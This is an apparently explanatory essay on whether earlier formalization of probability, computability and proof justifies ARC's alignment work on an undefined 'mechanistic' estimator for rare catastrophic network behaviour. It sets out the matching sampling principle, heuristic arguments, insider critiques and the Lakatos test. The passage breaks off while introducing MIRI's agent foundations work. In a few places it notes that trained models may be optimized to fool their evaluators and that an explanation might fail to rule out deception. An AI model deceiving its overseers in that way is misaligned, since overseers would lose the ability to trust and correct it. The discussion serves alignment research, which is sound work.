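# Does the formalization of probability, computability and proof justify alignment research on undefined concepts?

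## What a mechanistic estimator is and why its missing definition matters

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of this research has an informal target, a goal stated with a concept that has no agreed precise definition. The leading case comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research organisation that wants to build a mechanistic estimator. This is an algorithm that predicts a neural network's average behaviour from the network's structure rather than from samples of its behaviour. ARC has said how fast and accurate such an algorithm should be, but it has not been able to say exactly what "mechanistic" means.

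Defenders of this kind of work point to the history of mathematics. People reasoned about chance, carried out calculations and judged proofs long before anyone formalized probability, computability or proof. Formalizing a concept means replacing an informal understanding of it with a precise mathematical definition that theorems can use. Critics answer that theoretical work without a clear criterion of success can go on for years and produce nothing usable. Which side the history supports depends on what the defenders infer from it and on what a definition of "mechanistic" would be needed for.

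### Failures too rare to sample

ARC is interested in estimators because developers want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman and colleagues describe a catastrophe detector, a separate program that reads each output of the model and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not. The average of those values over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of catastrophe. If developers could estimate that probability accurately and with little compute, they could train the model to reduce it, searching for the kinds of input that raise it and adjusting the model in response.

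The usual way to estimate an average is to run the system on random inputs and average the results. This method, called sampling, works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If a failure has a probability of one in a million and the developer tries 100,000 random inputs, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures, which would make the estimate zero. Yet a model with that failure rate would fail about a thousand times a day if it answered a billion requests daily.

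Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that estimating a probability p by sampling N inputs is less accurate than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple layered neural network.) This is because, for small p, sampling has a mean squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero has a squared error of p². Training has the same weakness, because the standard method adjusts a network's weights in response to sampled examples. A dangerous event that never appears in the examples doesn't affect the weights, and Wu and colleagues warn that the trained model may not account for it.

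Knowing a model's structure can make a small probability much easier to estimate. In an example from Neyman and colleagues, someone studies the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, then infers from the structure of the model and its inputs that the conditions are independent. Each has a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the detector's output would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition separately takes roughly a million runs, or three million in total.

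That saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC therefore uses heuristic arguments, its name for deductive but revisable arguments for an estimate. These typically treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. For example, suppose a circuit reads three random bits and outputs 1 if the first and second bits are both 1 and the second and third bits are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being both 1, so treating the pairs as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. But both pairs include the second bit, and once someone notices this, the estimate rises to the correct value, 1/8.

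The three-million-run calculation is still not a fully mechanistic estimate, because it uses sampling to get the probability of each condition. ARC would like to replace that sampling too.

### The working rule

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Michael Winer, gives the organisation's usual rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unseen input-output behaviour looks like behaviour you have seen. The rule applies to any object, not just to the network as a whole. Under this rule, a researcher cannot conclude that the average error is low because it is low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons rise and fall together in general because they do so on 100 samples. Building a complicated object out of the network and sampling that does not get round the rule.

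Neyman and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. A function reads n bits and returns a number. The only available argument about its structure supports an estimate of 0 for its average output and is otherwise uninformative. Someone then runs the function on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time.

A sampling estimator now returns 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ. It counts a 1 for each of the 100 inputs checked and keeps the default of 0 for every other input, because nothing known about the structure connects the unchecked inputs to the checked ones. With n = 10, the mechanistic estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.098. With n = 30, it is less than one in ten million.

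This will look perverse to a statistician. Suppose the function can only return 0 or 1, and someone picked the 100 inputs at random, allowing repeats. If the true average were 0.098, the chance of getting a hundred ones in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁰¹. ARC accepts that random samples are very likely to be representative. It replies that if the function always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and a mechanistic estimator that has this explanation will also return 1. ARC wants the estimate to depend on the reason for all those ones, and sampling can show only that some reason exists.

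Winer objects to sampling the model because training has heavily optimized its parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, so good behaviour on the inputs someone checked is weak evidence about the rest. Nothing has optimized the outside world in that way, so Winer accepts ordinary sampling to learn, say, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice. Winer concedes that the concept gets more confusing once sampling is banned for the model but allowed for the data.

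It is also hard to tell which algorithms obey the rule. Neyman and colleagues offer a quick test, whether the algorithm avoids random sampling, but say it is not entirely correct. Winer gives an example where it fails. Take the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, score each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Pick m of the numbers at random and add up their scores. Dividing the total by m gives the sampling estimate, which assumes the unchecked numbers are similar to the checked ones. Dividing the same total by 2³⁰ gives a mechanistic estimate, which leaves every unchecked number at a default score of zero. Both estimates use the same random sample, so the test can't distinguish them. They differ only in the assumption behind the divisor, and that assumption makes the second one mechanistic.

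### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 ARC has organised its work around the matching sampling principle (MSP), a conjecture that contains the undefined word "mechanistic". The MSP holds that, for every network architecture, some mechanistic estimator given suitable advice is at least as accurate as sampling when both use the same amount of compute. Advice, which ARC also calls an explanation, is a string that describes a particular network's structure. It can be about as long as the network's list of parameters, and it need not be human-readable.

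This is a bold claim. Wu and colleagues propose a similar conjecture and note that it implies we should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. The principle only requires the estimator to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random computations and there is time to check 512 of them, a mechanistic estimator will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling even in such cases would far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, and so make rare catastrophes measurable.

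ARC has written formulas for how much compute the estimator may use and how accurate it must be. The only undefined word in the principle is "mechanistic". Without that word, the principle would be trivially true, because sampling is itself an estimator and always matches sampling.

The rest of the statement was precise enough for Neyman and colleagues to find and fix a loophole. ARC's first version required only an estimate of a network's average output, so the advice could simply contain the answer. Their revision requires good estimates, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the network, and the advice must be fixed before the question is drawn. This closes the loophole because a short advice string can't hold all the answers. A similar loophole in "mechanistic" would be much harder to spot, because there is no agreed wording to examine.

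ARC acknowledges that it has not defined "mechanistic". "We do not have a formal definition," Neyman and colleagues wrote in 2025, adding that their opinions about what counts as mechanistic were strong enough for the principle to guide their research. In 2026 Winer wrote that ARC uses the word "even though we don't have a clear definition of it", and told readers not to expect a complete sense of the concept from the essay. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, sounds more confident. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he credits ARC with a "fairly precise sense" of what it means to explain a network, precise enough to make it obvious that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks. These statements are compatible, because colleagues can agree in nearly every case they meet and still be unable to write down a test that an outsider could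 apply.

Without a definition of "mechanistic", the principle can gain support case by case, but a decisive refutation is out of reach. To confirm it for one type of network, ARC has to produce an algorithm and persuade readers that it is mechanistic, which clear cases allow. To refute it, a critic would have to show that for some architecture no mechanistic estimator is good enough. That claim covers every mechanistic algorithm, including those nobody has written yet, and it is hard to see how a proof could start without a definition, or at least an agreed property that all such algorithms share.

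### The argument from precedent

ARC's researchers have themselves compared their goal with proof. An earlier ARC post, *Research update*, likens a proof verifier to a heuristic estimator. A proof verifier is a program that reads a formal statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that would read a mathematical expression and some heuristic arguments about it, and return a best estimate of its value. Mathematicians could recognise a good proof long before anyone had rules that a program could check, and a defender of ARC can say that heuristic arguments are now at that earlier stage. Spelled out, the argument from precedent runs like this:

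1. Mathematicians did valuable work with probability, computability and proof while those concepts were still informal.
2. Each of the three concepts eventually received a precise definition that theorems could use.
3. The concept of a mechanistic estimate resembles those three concepts as they were before formalization: the people who use it agree about clear cases, and it guides their research.
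4. Therefore "mechanistic estimator" is an acceptable research target, even though nobody has defined it.

Calling the lack of a definition "acceptable" can mean two different things. In the weak sense, it means only that the lack is not a decisive objection. One historical case of good work on an undefined concept is enough to establish this, because it refutes the demand that researchers define their terms before they begin. But the same argument applies to every programme centred on an undefined concept, including hopeless ones, so it cannot show that ARC's programme is worth pursuing.

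The strong form predicts that a definition will probably be found. Three successes are weak evidence for this, particularly when defenders chose them because they succeeded. To support the prediction, we would need some idea of how many informal concepts were never defined, and the resemblance in premise 3 would have to be close. The prediction also doesn't include a date. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. A definition found after that point would prove the strong form right but be of little use to ARC.

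Christiano also appeals to a different part of history, arguing that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computation. This is a record of explaining phenomena, not of defining concepts. It supports Christiano's belief that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but Christiano puts the odds that anyone can find them with reasonable effort at less than even. Neither estimate bears on whether "mechanistic" will get a definition.

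People who trust the precedent think ARC should continue from the clear cases and expect a definition to emerge from the work. Others fear drift, in which a programme's goals or standards shift until nobody can tell whether it is succeeding, and think that without a definition ARC lacks a check it needs. A third group would do without a definition and judge ARC by whether its algorithms outperform sampling when given the same amount of computation.

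## The case from precedent: useful concepts are often defined late

ARC's researchers made the case from precedent most directly in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which introduced the heuristic estimator. They write that formalizing proof "played a central role in modern mathematics and computer science" and that, in the best case, formalizing heuristic arguments could "open up analogous intellectual territory".

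This claim is about the reward for success and leaves open how likely success is. Its only precedent is proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds comparisons with conditional expectation and subjective probability, but only to explain how an estimator should behave. Adding probability and computability as precedents alongside proof is a natural extension of the argument.

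ARC has hoped to use a formal account of heuristic reasoning to define "mechanistic anomalies", strange events inside a network that could warn of bad behaviour. Daniel Filan (2023) describes this possible use in his introduction to an interview with Mark Xu. The definition is still missing, and in 2026 ARC's Michael Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

Another member of ARC's staff takes a more general view in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical post by a former ARC researcher. The staff member argues that a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would very likely be useful for something, even if the current plans for it change. The former researcher replied that such a framework would also have to handle brute facts that networks learn from data, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".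 The staff member came to agree that no realistic application could avoid dealing with such facts.

### Proof verifiers and heuristic estimators

The comparison with proof goes part by part:

| | Checking a proof | Making a heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A formal statement, which is true or false | A formal expression, which has a numerical value |
| The support offered | A purported proof | One or more heuristic arguments |
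| How people write the support | In a formal language for proofs | In a formal language for heuristic arguments |
| The program | A proof verifier | A heuristic estimator |
| What it returns | Proved, disproved or neither | A best estimate of the value |
| What makes it a good program | Soundness and completeness | A list of desired properties, some of them still informal |

The middle column describes work that is already done. Soundness means that the verifier never accepts a proof of a false statement, and completeness means that every statement that follows from the axioms has a proof the verifier will accept. The right-hand column describes what ARC would like to build. Neither program has to produce its own arguments, so an estimate can be only as good as the arguments someone supplies.

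In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues illustrate how the estimator should behave when estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty should be 90. If someone proves that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5, because the other nineteen digits still count as 4.5 each. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 should bring it back to 90. Given proofs for all twenty digits, the estimator should return the exact sum, 78.

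An estimator must always return a number, whereas a verifier need not output anything until it receives a proof. The estimator must also combine arguments, since some may support a higher estimate and others a lower one. A verifier doesn't need to do this because a single proof settles its question.

The comparison is weaker on what makes an argument valid. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator puts their sum at 0 because it has no information about them. Given a proof that A is +1, it should raise its estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen however good the estimator is. Soundness guarantees that a valid proof has a true conclusion. Heuristic arguments have no guarantee that simple, so it is harder to say what "valid" means for them.

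Logicians were able to formalize mathematical reasoning in stages. Propositional logic covers only statements built with words such as "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists", which most of mathematics needs. Christiano and colleagues hope circuits can be a similar first step. Checking a propositional tautology means checking that an expression is true for every setting of its variables, and the analogous task for a circuit is to estimate heuristically how often it outputs 1 on random inputs. If researchers could do this coherently, they might extend the method to arguments with quantifiers and abstractions.

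Even this restricted problem is hard, because the presumption of independence doesn't cover every case. Suppose each of three bits is 1 with probability 1/2, each pair of bits is 1 together with probability 3/8, and we want to estimate the probability that all three are 1. If we assume the second and third bits are independent given the first, the estimate is 9/32. But that assumption also implies that the second and third bits are both 1 with probability 5/16, which contradicts the given 3/8. An estimator needs a general rule for making a default guess from such partial information. Christiano and colleagues think finding one is the largest difficulty that sets formalizing heuristic arguments apart from formalizing proofs.

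### Agreement on cases

Defenders of an undefined concept need evidence that there is a concept to define. ARC's best evidence comes from number theory, where mathematicians largely agree on which heuristic arguments are good.

The main example is the estimate for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/ln²N, and there would be about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N grows, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs. Nobody had proved this claim, the twin prime conjecture, when Christiano and colleagues wrote.

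Mathematicians can correct for the fact that the two events are not quite independent. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. The primes 5, 7, 11 and so on each bring a further, smaller reduction. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30 per cent.

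The first argument also predicts about N/ln²N pairs of primes of the form (x, x + 1), and it gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. One extra observation shows that this conclusion is false. Any two consecutive numbers include an even one, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

An estimate can also miss by chance. The uncorrected argument predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. Nobody takes this as a sign that the argument is bad. Mathematicians can tell bad luck from a missed connection, and a legitimate correction from an arbitrary one, without a definition of a good heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with putting the underlying rule, independence by default, into words in 2012.

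From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90 per cent. They warn readers not to take these figures too seriously. Without a formal standard, they could not rule out their own bias or measure how often an equally convincing argument supports something false. That error rate matters more for the case from precedent than the survey's percentages do, because a style of reasoning that can support any claim would also score well on the survey.

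### A test that needs no definition

The agreement on cases lets Christiano and colleagues judge a candidate estimator without first defining what makes an argument good. They propose collecting triples of a quantity, an estimate of it and the informal argument for that estimate. One triple might contain the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, the corrected estimate and the reasoning behind it.

For each triple, someone translates the informal argument into the estimator's formal language. This may be laborious but should not require new ideas. The estimator passes the first part of the test if it returns the expected estimate when given the translation. Opponents then add whatever misleading arguments they can devise, and the estimate should change little.

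The second part requires recognising misleading arguments, which nobody has defined either. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing quantities for which any large revision would astonish experts. A good argument that substantially changed the twin prime estimate would be a major event in number theory, so an argument that changes the estimator's answer that much is probably spurious. How large a change to allow depends on the case. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits, and treating its outputs as independent random strings gives a probability of about 63 per cent that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. Arguments that shift this figure by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be major news in cryptography.

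An estimator could pass on any fixed list of triples by having the answers written into it. The remedy, as in machine learning, is to hold some triples back. Christiano and colleagues planned to publish a larger list and keep a private set for testing.

This answers part of the critics' complaint, because a programme with an informal target can still have a test that a candidate may fail. Christiano and colleagues believed that every fully precise estimator then in existence would fail the test by accepting spurious arguments. But the test measures agreement with expert mathematicians and can't show that they are right. Testers can also try only some of the possible sets of misleading arguments, and an estimator is supposed to withstand them all. ARC doesn't seem to have made the proposed test its standard measure of progress, either. When it adopted the matching sampling principle in 2025,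 Neyman wrote that its researchers had previously had no particular benchmark for judging their progress.

### The same argument elsewhere in alignment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of alignment, had defended theoretical work this way for years before ARC did. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, uses causality as his example. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers turned the mathematics into software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser places each sub-problem of alignment somewhere on the same path.

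MIRI later called this kind of work "deconfusion". In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) describes it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena and recorded his understanding in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed these into a few equations. Another is Archimedes, who did useful work in what we now call calculus long before anyone turned it into a formal method that others could learn. A footnote adds the formal foundations of mathematics, an example close to ARC's own precedent.

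Faraday and Archimedes got results without a formal theory, and their fields advanced much faster once they had one. The examples are less reassuring for a programme with a deadline, because Faraday could check his intuitions against experiments every day, and the gap between Archimedes and calculus was close to two thousand years. Soares himself thinks haste is essential, because AI developers may not need clear concepts to build something dangerous.

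In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) calls a definition the "True Name" of a concept if it still works when someone optimizes hard against it. Most measures fail this test. In Wentworth's telling, a Soviet factory made tiny, useless nails when it was rewarded for the number produced, then huge, useless ones when it was rewarded for total weight. Alignment research seeks more robust definitions because an AI system trained to score well on a poor definition of good behaviour would find far more ingenious ways to exploit it.

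Wentworth also suggests how to recognise a True Name. It should show up in many different instances of the concept, and proofs and experiments should show that whatever satisfies the definition has the other properties people expect. In an example from the discussion under *Why Agent Foundations?*, someone trying to define force in 1665 could have measured it by how far it stretched a spring, but would have had little reason to expect that measure to work elsewhere. We have confidence in the modern concept because it relates very reliably to mass and acceleration. For mathematical concepts such as probability, the evidence comes mainly from theorems that connect them to other concepts.

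MIRI's and Wentworth's research aims to produce a definition. That was also true of ARC's research in 2022, when its open problem was to find an estimator that would formalize heuristic reasoning. It is less true of the matching sampling principle, in which "mechanistic" is a condition on an algorithm that ARC wants for other reasons. Precedents about concepts that researchers eventually defined therefore fit ARC's 2022 goal better than they fit the principle. Wentworth's argument also gives little support to relying on an undefined concept in a finished safety system. He concedes that people may stumble on methods that work, as they did with some unbreakable codes, but warns that without the True Name they might not discover a failure until too late.

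### Defining the wrong concept

The best general reason to tolerate an informal target is that researchers who define it early may formalize the wrong concept. If they must define their terms before they start, they will choose something they can already write down, and their theorems may then be about something nobody needed.

Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately bad example of a precisely defined estimator. It accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds it has. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. A reasonable default estimate for the product AB is 1/4, but the only provable bounds are 0 and 1, so this estimator returns 1/2. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so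 they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

A bad definition can look much more sensible than that. Wentworth imagines engineers who want a device to leak no information by radio, and who define "no leak" as zero correlation between the radio signal and the device's internal signals. Suppose an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio leaks its square. The correlation is zero, but a listener can tell whether the internal signal was 0. The right definition is zero mutual information, which rules out every statistical connection. One commenter objected that a finite sample can't confirm that mutual information is zero. Others replied that it is still the right target, and that a close approximation is good enough if it stays close in new conditions.

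The same could easily have happened with "mechanistic". If ARC had defined it by its quick test, the absence of random sampling, that definition would have excluded Winer's randomized estimator. It would also have admitted an algorithm that checks the first thousand inputs in order and assumes the rest behave the same way, which is exactly the assumption ARC wants to forbid.

Muehlhauser also worries in MIRI's 2013 essay that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave something out. A definition that is almost right can then make people stop looking for a better one. Muehlhauser's example of such an omission is Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. Some very sophisticated thinkers declared that it had solved the problem of induction, but he says it had not,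 for fairly subtle reasons.

All this is a reason to avoid committing to a definition early, but researchers should still propose definitions, because flaws are easier to see in a precise proposal than in a vague idea. The midpoint estimator was precise enough for someone to calculate that its answers add up to 2, and engineers can discover what is wrong with zero correlation because they can test it.

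The argument also wrongly assumes that when a definition and an intuition conflict, the definition is always at fault. Soares points out that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, and it seemed absurd that adding 8 to infinity should leave it unchanged. Later mathematicians kept the absurd-looking result and gave up the intuition. If a proposed definition of "mechanistic" conflicts with ARC's judgement about a particular algorithm, ARC's researchers will have to decide which to change.

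## The case for worry: theory without success criteria can drift

ARC's researchers would be making that choice by their own judgement, and outsiders have no test that could show them to be wrong. This is why some people worry about drift. They can accept that good work on an undefined concept is possible, but they doubt that anyone could tell, five or ten years in, whether a particular programme was doing it.

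### How a programme drifts

When a goal has no definition, the people who produce a result usually also decide whether it counts, because they have the best-trained sense of what the goal is. This can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Researchers join a programme because they find its central idea promising, and those who stop finding it promising tend to leave, so the average confidence of those who remain can rise even if the evidence stays the same.

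Failures also become easy to reclassify. Suppose ARC builds an estimator and it does badly on some network. The whole approach may be wrong, but ARC could instead conclude that the advice was poor, that the estimator wasn't really mechanistic, or that the network's behaviour had no structure to exploit. Any of these might be true, but nobody has said in advance which failures would count against the programme.

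David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports that its research relied on the belief that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. He gives the Hadamard conjecture as an awkward case. According to the conjecture, for any multiple of four, one can fill a square grid with that many rows and columns with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason for it. Given their belief, they had to hold that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Without a formal language for explanations, failing to find one can't show that none exists.

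A student can learn a defined concept from a textbook and then notice when the teacher misuses it, but newcomers have to learn an undefined concept from the people who already have it, by proposing examples and seeing which ones those people accept. Newcomers who remain confused can't tell whether the concept is flawed or they have misunderstood it, and out of politeness they may assume they have misunderstood.

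A definition would also let someone prove that the goal is unreachable. For about two thousand years, people tried to divide any angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists, and mathematicians could stop looking. His proof depended on exact rules for using the tools, because making two marks on the straightedge is enough to make trisection possible. ARC's working rule isn't exact enough to support such a proof. If the search for mechanistic estimators is hopeless, researchers could continue it until they run out of money or patience.

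### Lakatos's test

Shifting goals are not always a bad sign, since researchers also change them when they learn something. In a 1970 essay on scientific research programmes, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good changes from bad ones. He thought a programme has a hard core of ideas that its members will not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

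Astronomers made the same kind of adjustment twice in the nineteenth century, proposing an unseen planet to protect Newton's theory from an observation that didn't fit it. The first was to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier proposed the second, Vulcan, because Mercury's orbit was also slightly off. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and a new theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Both proposals were respectable because each predicted something astronomers could look for.

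The test suits informal targets because it doesn't require a definition at the start. It evaluates a series of changes by what each one added. For a theoretical programme, the equivalent of a new fact is a new theorem or algorithm that the change helped researchers find.

ARC's record on this test is mixed. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, wrote before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle that its work had been getting less specific over time, and he was unsure how specific it should be. Vaguer claims are harder to refute, so from the outside this looks like degeneration, but Hilton's reason for the change was that ARC had concentrated too much on one narrow idea of what an explanation is. The matching sampling principle reversed the trend by committing ARC to formulas for accuracy and compute. ARC has since published an algorithm that beats sampling on wide random networks, which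 is a modest progressive step by Lakatos's standard.

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no time limit for it to do so. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with one while being honest about its poor record. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit rules nothing out. Physicists can wait for a programme to recover, because the planets will still be there to study in a century. Alignment researchers may need results before AI developers build much more capable systems, so a programme that would eventually have recovered can still fail by being too late.

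### An account from inside ARC

Matolcsi's posts, which include *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), are the most detailed public evidence that ARC's goals were hard to state precisely. Soon after joining, he noticed that ARC had never written down many of the main questions it was working on, and he volunteered to do it, with ARC's support. But he repeatedly failed to describe the plans to the satisfaction of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood the whole agenda best, so he kept postponing the work. He left after fifteen months, having come to think that the ambitious version of the agenda had roughly no chance of success. He wrote the posts only after leaving, and warned that they probably misrepresented some of Christiano and Xu's views.

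ARC often answered objections by appealing to an undefined concept, saying that an explanation needs to capture only as much as the network itself "knows". Matolcsi begins to explain this phrase, adding that ARC's researchers sometimes spoke instead of what the training process "knows", but then breaks off and admits that he has just been repeating half-remembered words. He had learned to use the phrase as his colleagues did, but after more than a year of trying he still couldn't say what it meant.

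He also describes how ARC put off hard questions. When a discussion got stuck, the researchers would often agree to return to it once they knew how to handle brute facts that networks learn from data, such as which surname follows "Barack". ARC had made little progress on that problem. It was also a tempting excuse, because if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" could count as another brute fact about the data, an explanation of the model could be complete without ruling out deception.

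Matolcsi used to compare the agenda to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The mathematical and empirical researchers were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while the conceptual researchers were laying the road in New York by working out how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write. Both groups could truthfully report progress every month, but nobody could learn from those reports how much of the ocean was left to cross.

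This is one person's testimony, and it can be read in other ways. Christiano and Xu may have had a clear idea and explained it badly, and Matolcsi himself allows that ARC may have had solutions he failed to understand. Hilton's reply gives this more charitable reading some support. He thought the posts did a good job of describing ARC's overall plan, the common objections and ARC's usual responses, so Matolcsi had evidently understood the plan well enough for a colleague to recognise it. But Christiano commented in 2026 that on one of the central questions ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025", so at least some of what Matolcsi could not understand had not yet been worked out.

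Hilton mainly defended a smaller goal, a formal framework for explaining networks. He thought Matolcsi's objections to it came down to "that seems incredibly daunting and ambitious", and he basically agreed but still considered it a promising target. He also wrote that ARC's top priority should be to find concrete points of disagreement and test them. If ARC does this, it will be a good answer to the fear of drift, and by proposing it Hilton concedes that critics are right to raise the concern.

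Another critic compared ARC with Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). The critic said that anyone can draw a diagram in which great discoveries follow from such an idea. He thought ARC had drawn a similar diagram with heuristic arguments at its root, and had given too little evidence that they belonged there. He recommended working outwards from simple examples, because people can always patch a theory each time it meets an obstacle. Hilton admitted that many outsiders would put ARC in the same class as Wolfram, though he hoped ARC's claims were less overstated. He thought ARC needed both to persuade sceptics and to act confidently on its own convictions, and he wasn't sure how to balance the two.

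In 2026 Christiano replied to Matolcsi that ARC's answers had become bolder and easier to falsify. Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage. Neither did anything wrong, but the exchange also shows that when a research agenda keeps changing, an outsider's objections can go out of date before anyone has settled whether they were correct. Few people outside the organisation will have time to write new ones.

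### Momentum or fitness

Some concepts may stay informal because no crisp theory of them exists. In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised this doubt about intelligence, and called the more hopeful view "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists have precise equations for momentum and can prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment. A realist about rationality expects a theory of intelligence to look like the theory of momentum. Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, partly because human thought and neural networks are both so messy.

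Ngo was fairly optimistic about mathematics in general. He took its history as a starting estimate of how likely formalization is to succeed, but thought we should lower that estimate for concepts to do with intelligent thought. The successes with probability, computability and proof don't answer this objection, because the dispute is about whether the new concept is similar enough to them.

It is not obvious which side "mechanistic" falls on. It describes algorithms, and because these are mathematical objects, that favours momentum. But the heuristic estimator comes close to an idea Ngo listed as typical of realism, namely that, given the evidence, there is an objectively right degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. An estimator that returns the best estimate from a set of arguments works only if something like this is true. The matching sampling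 principle assumes less, because it requires only that estimates be good on average.

The comparison with fitness is less damaging to ARC in another respect. Biologists can measure fitness by counting offspring, which is a form of sampling, but they can't calculate it from the organism's structure with a short formula. ARC wants the calculation but doesn't need the formula to be short, because the advice for a network can be about as long as the network's list of parameters. A neural network could be as messy as an animal and still have an explanation of that length. Only the general rule for what counts as an explanation has to be simple.

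Ngo's distinction has not settled much. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, has "something like" in its title because the participants disagree even about what the disagreement is. One reader thought Ngo's post caricatured the realist view. Another view was that rationality is like fitness, but that a rough, qualitative understanding of it would still make AI safer. A sceptic replied by asking what anyone had built with the theory of fitness, compared with what engineers have built with physics. Ngo now endorses something very close to the realism he was criticising. His original question is still worth asking anyone who cites the precedents, although it may be impossible to answer before someone finds the theory or gives up.

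### MIRI's agent foundations research

The nearest precedent within alignment is MIRI's work on agent foundations, which is research on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. It became the institute's main focus in 2013. One of its problems was logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the research in 2016, described this as the challenge of assigning "reasonable" probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify. "Reasonable" was an informal target, much as "mechanistic" is for ARC.

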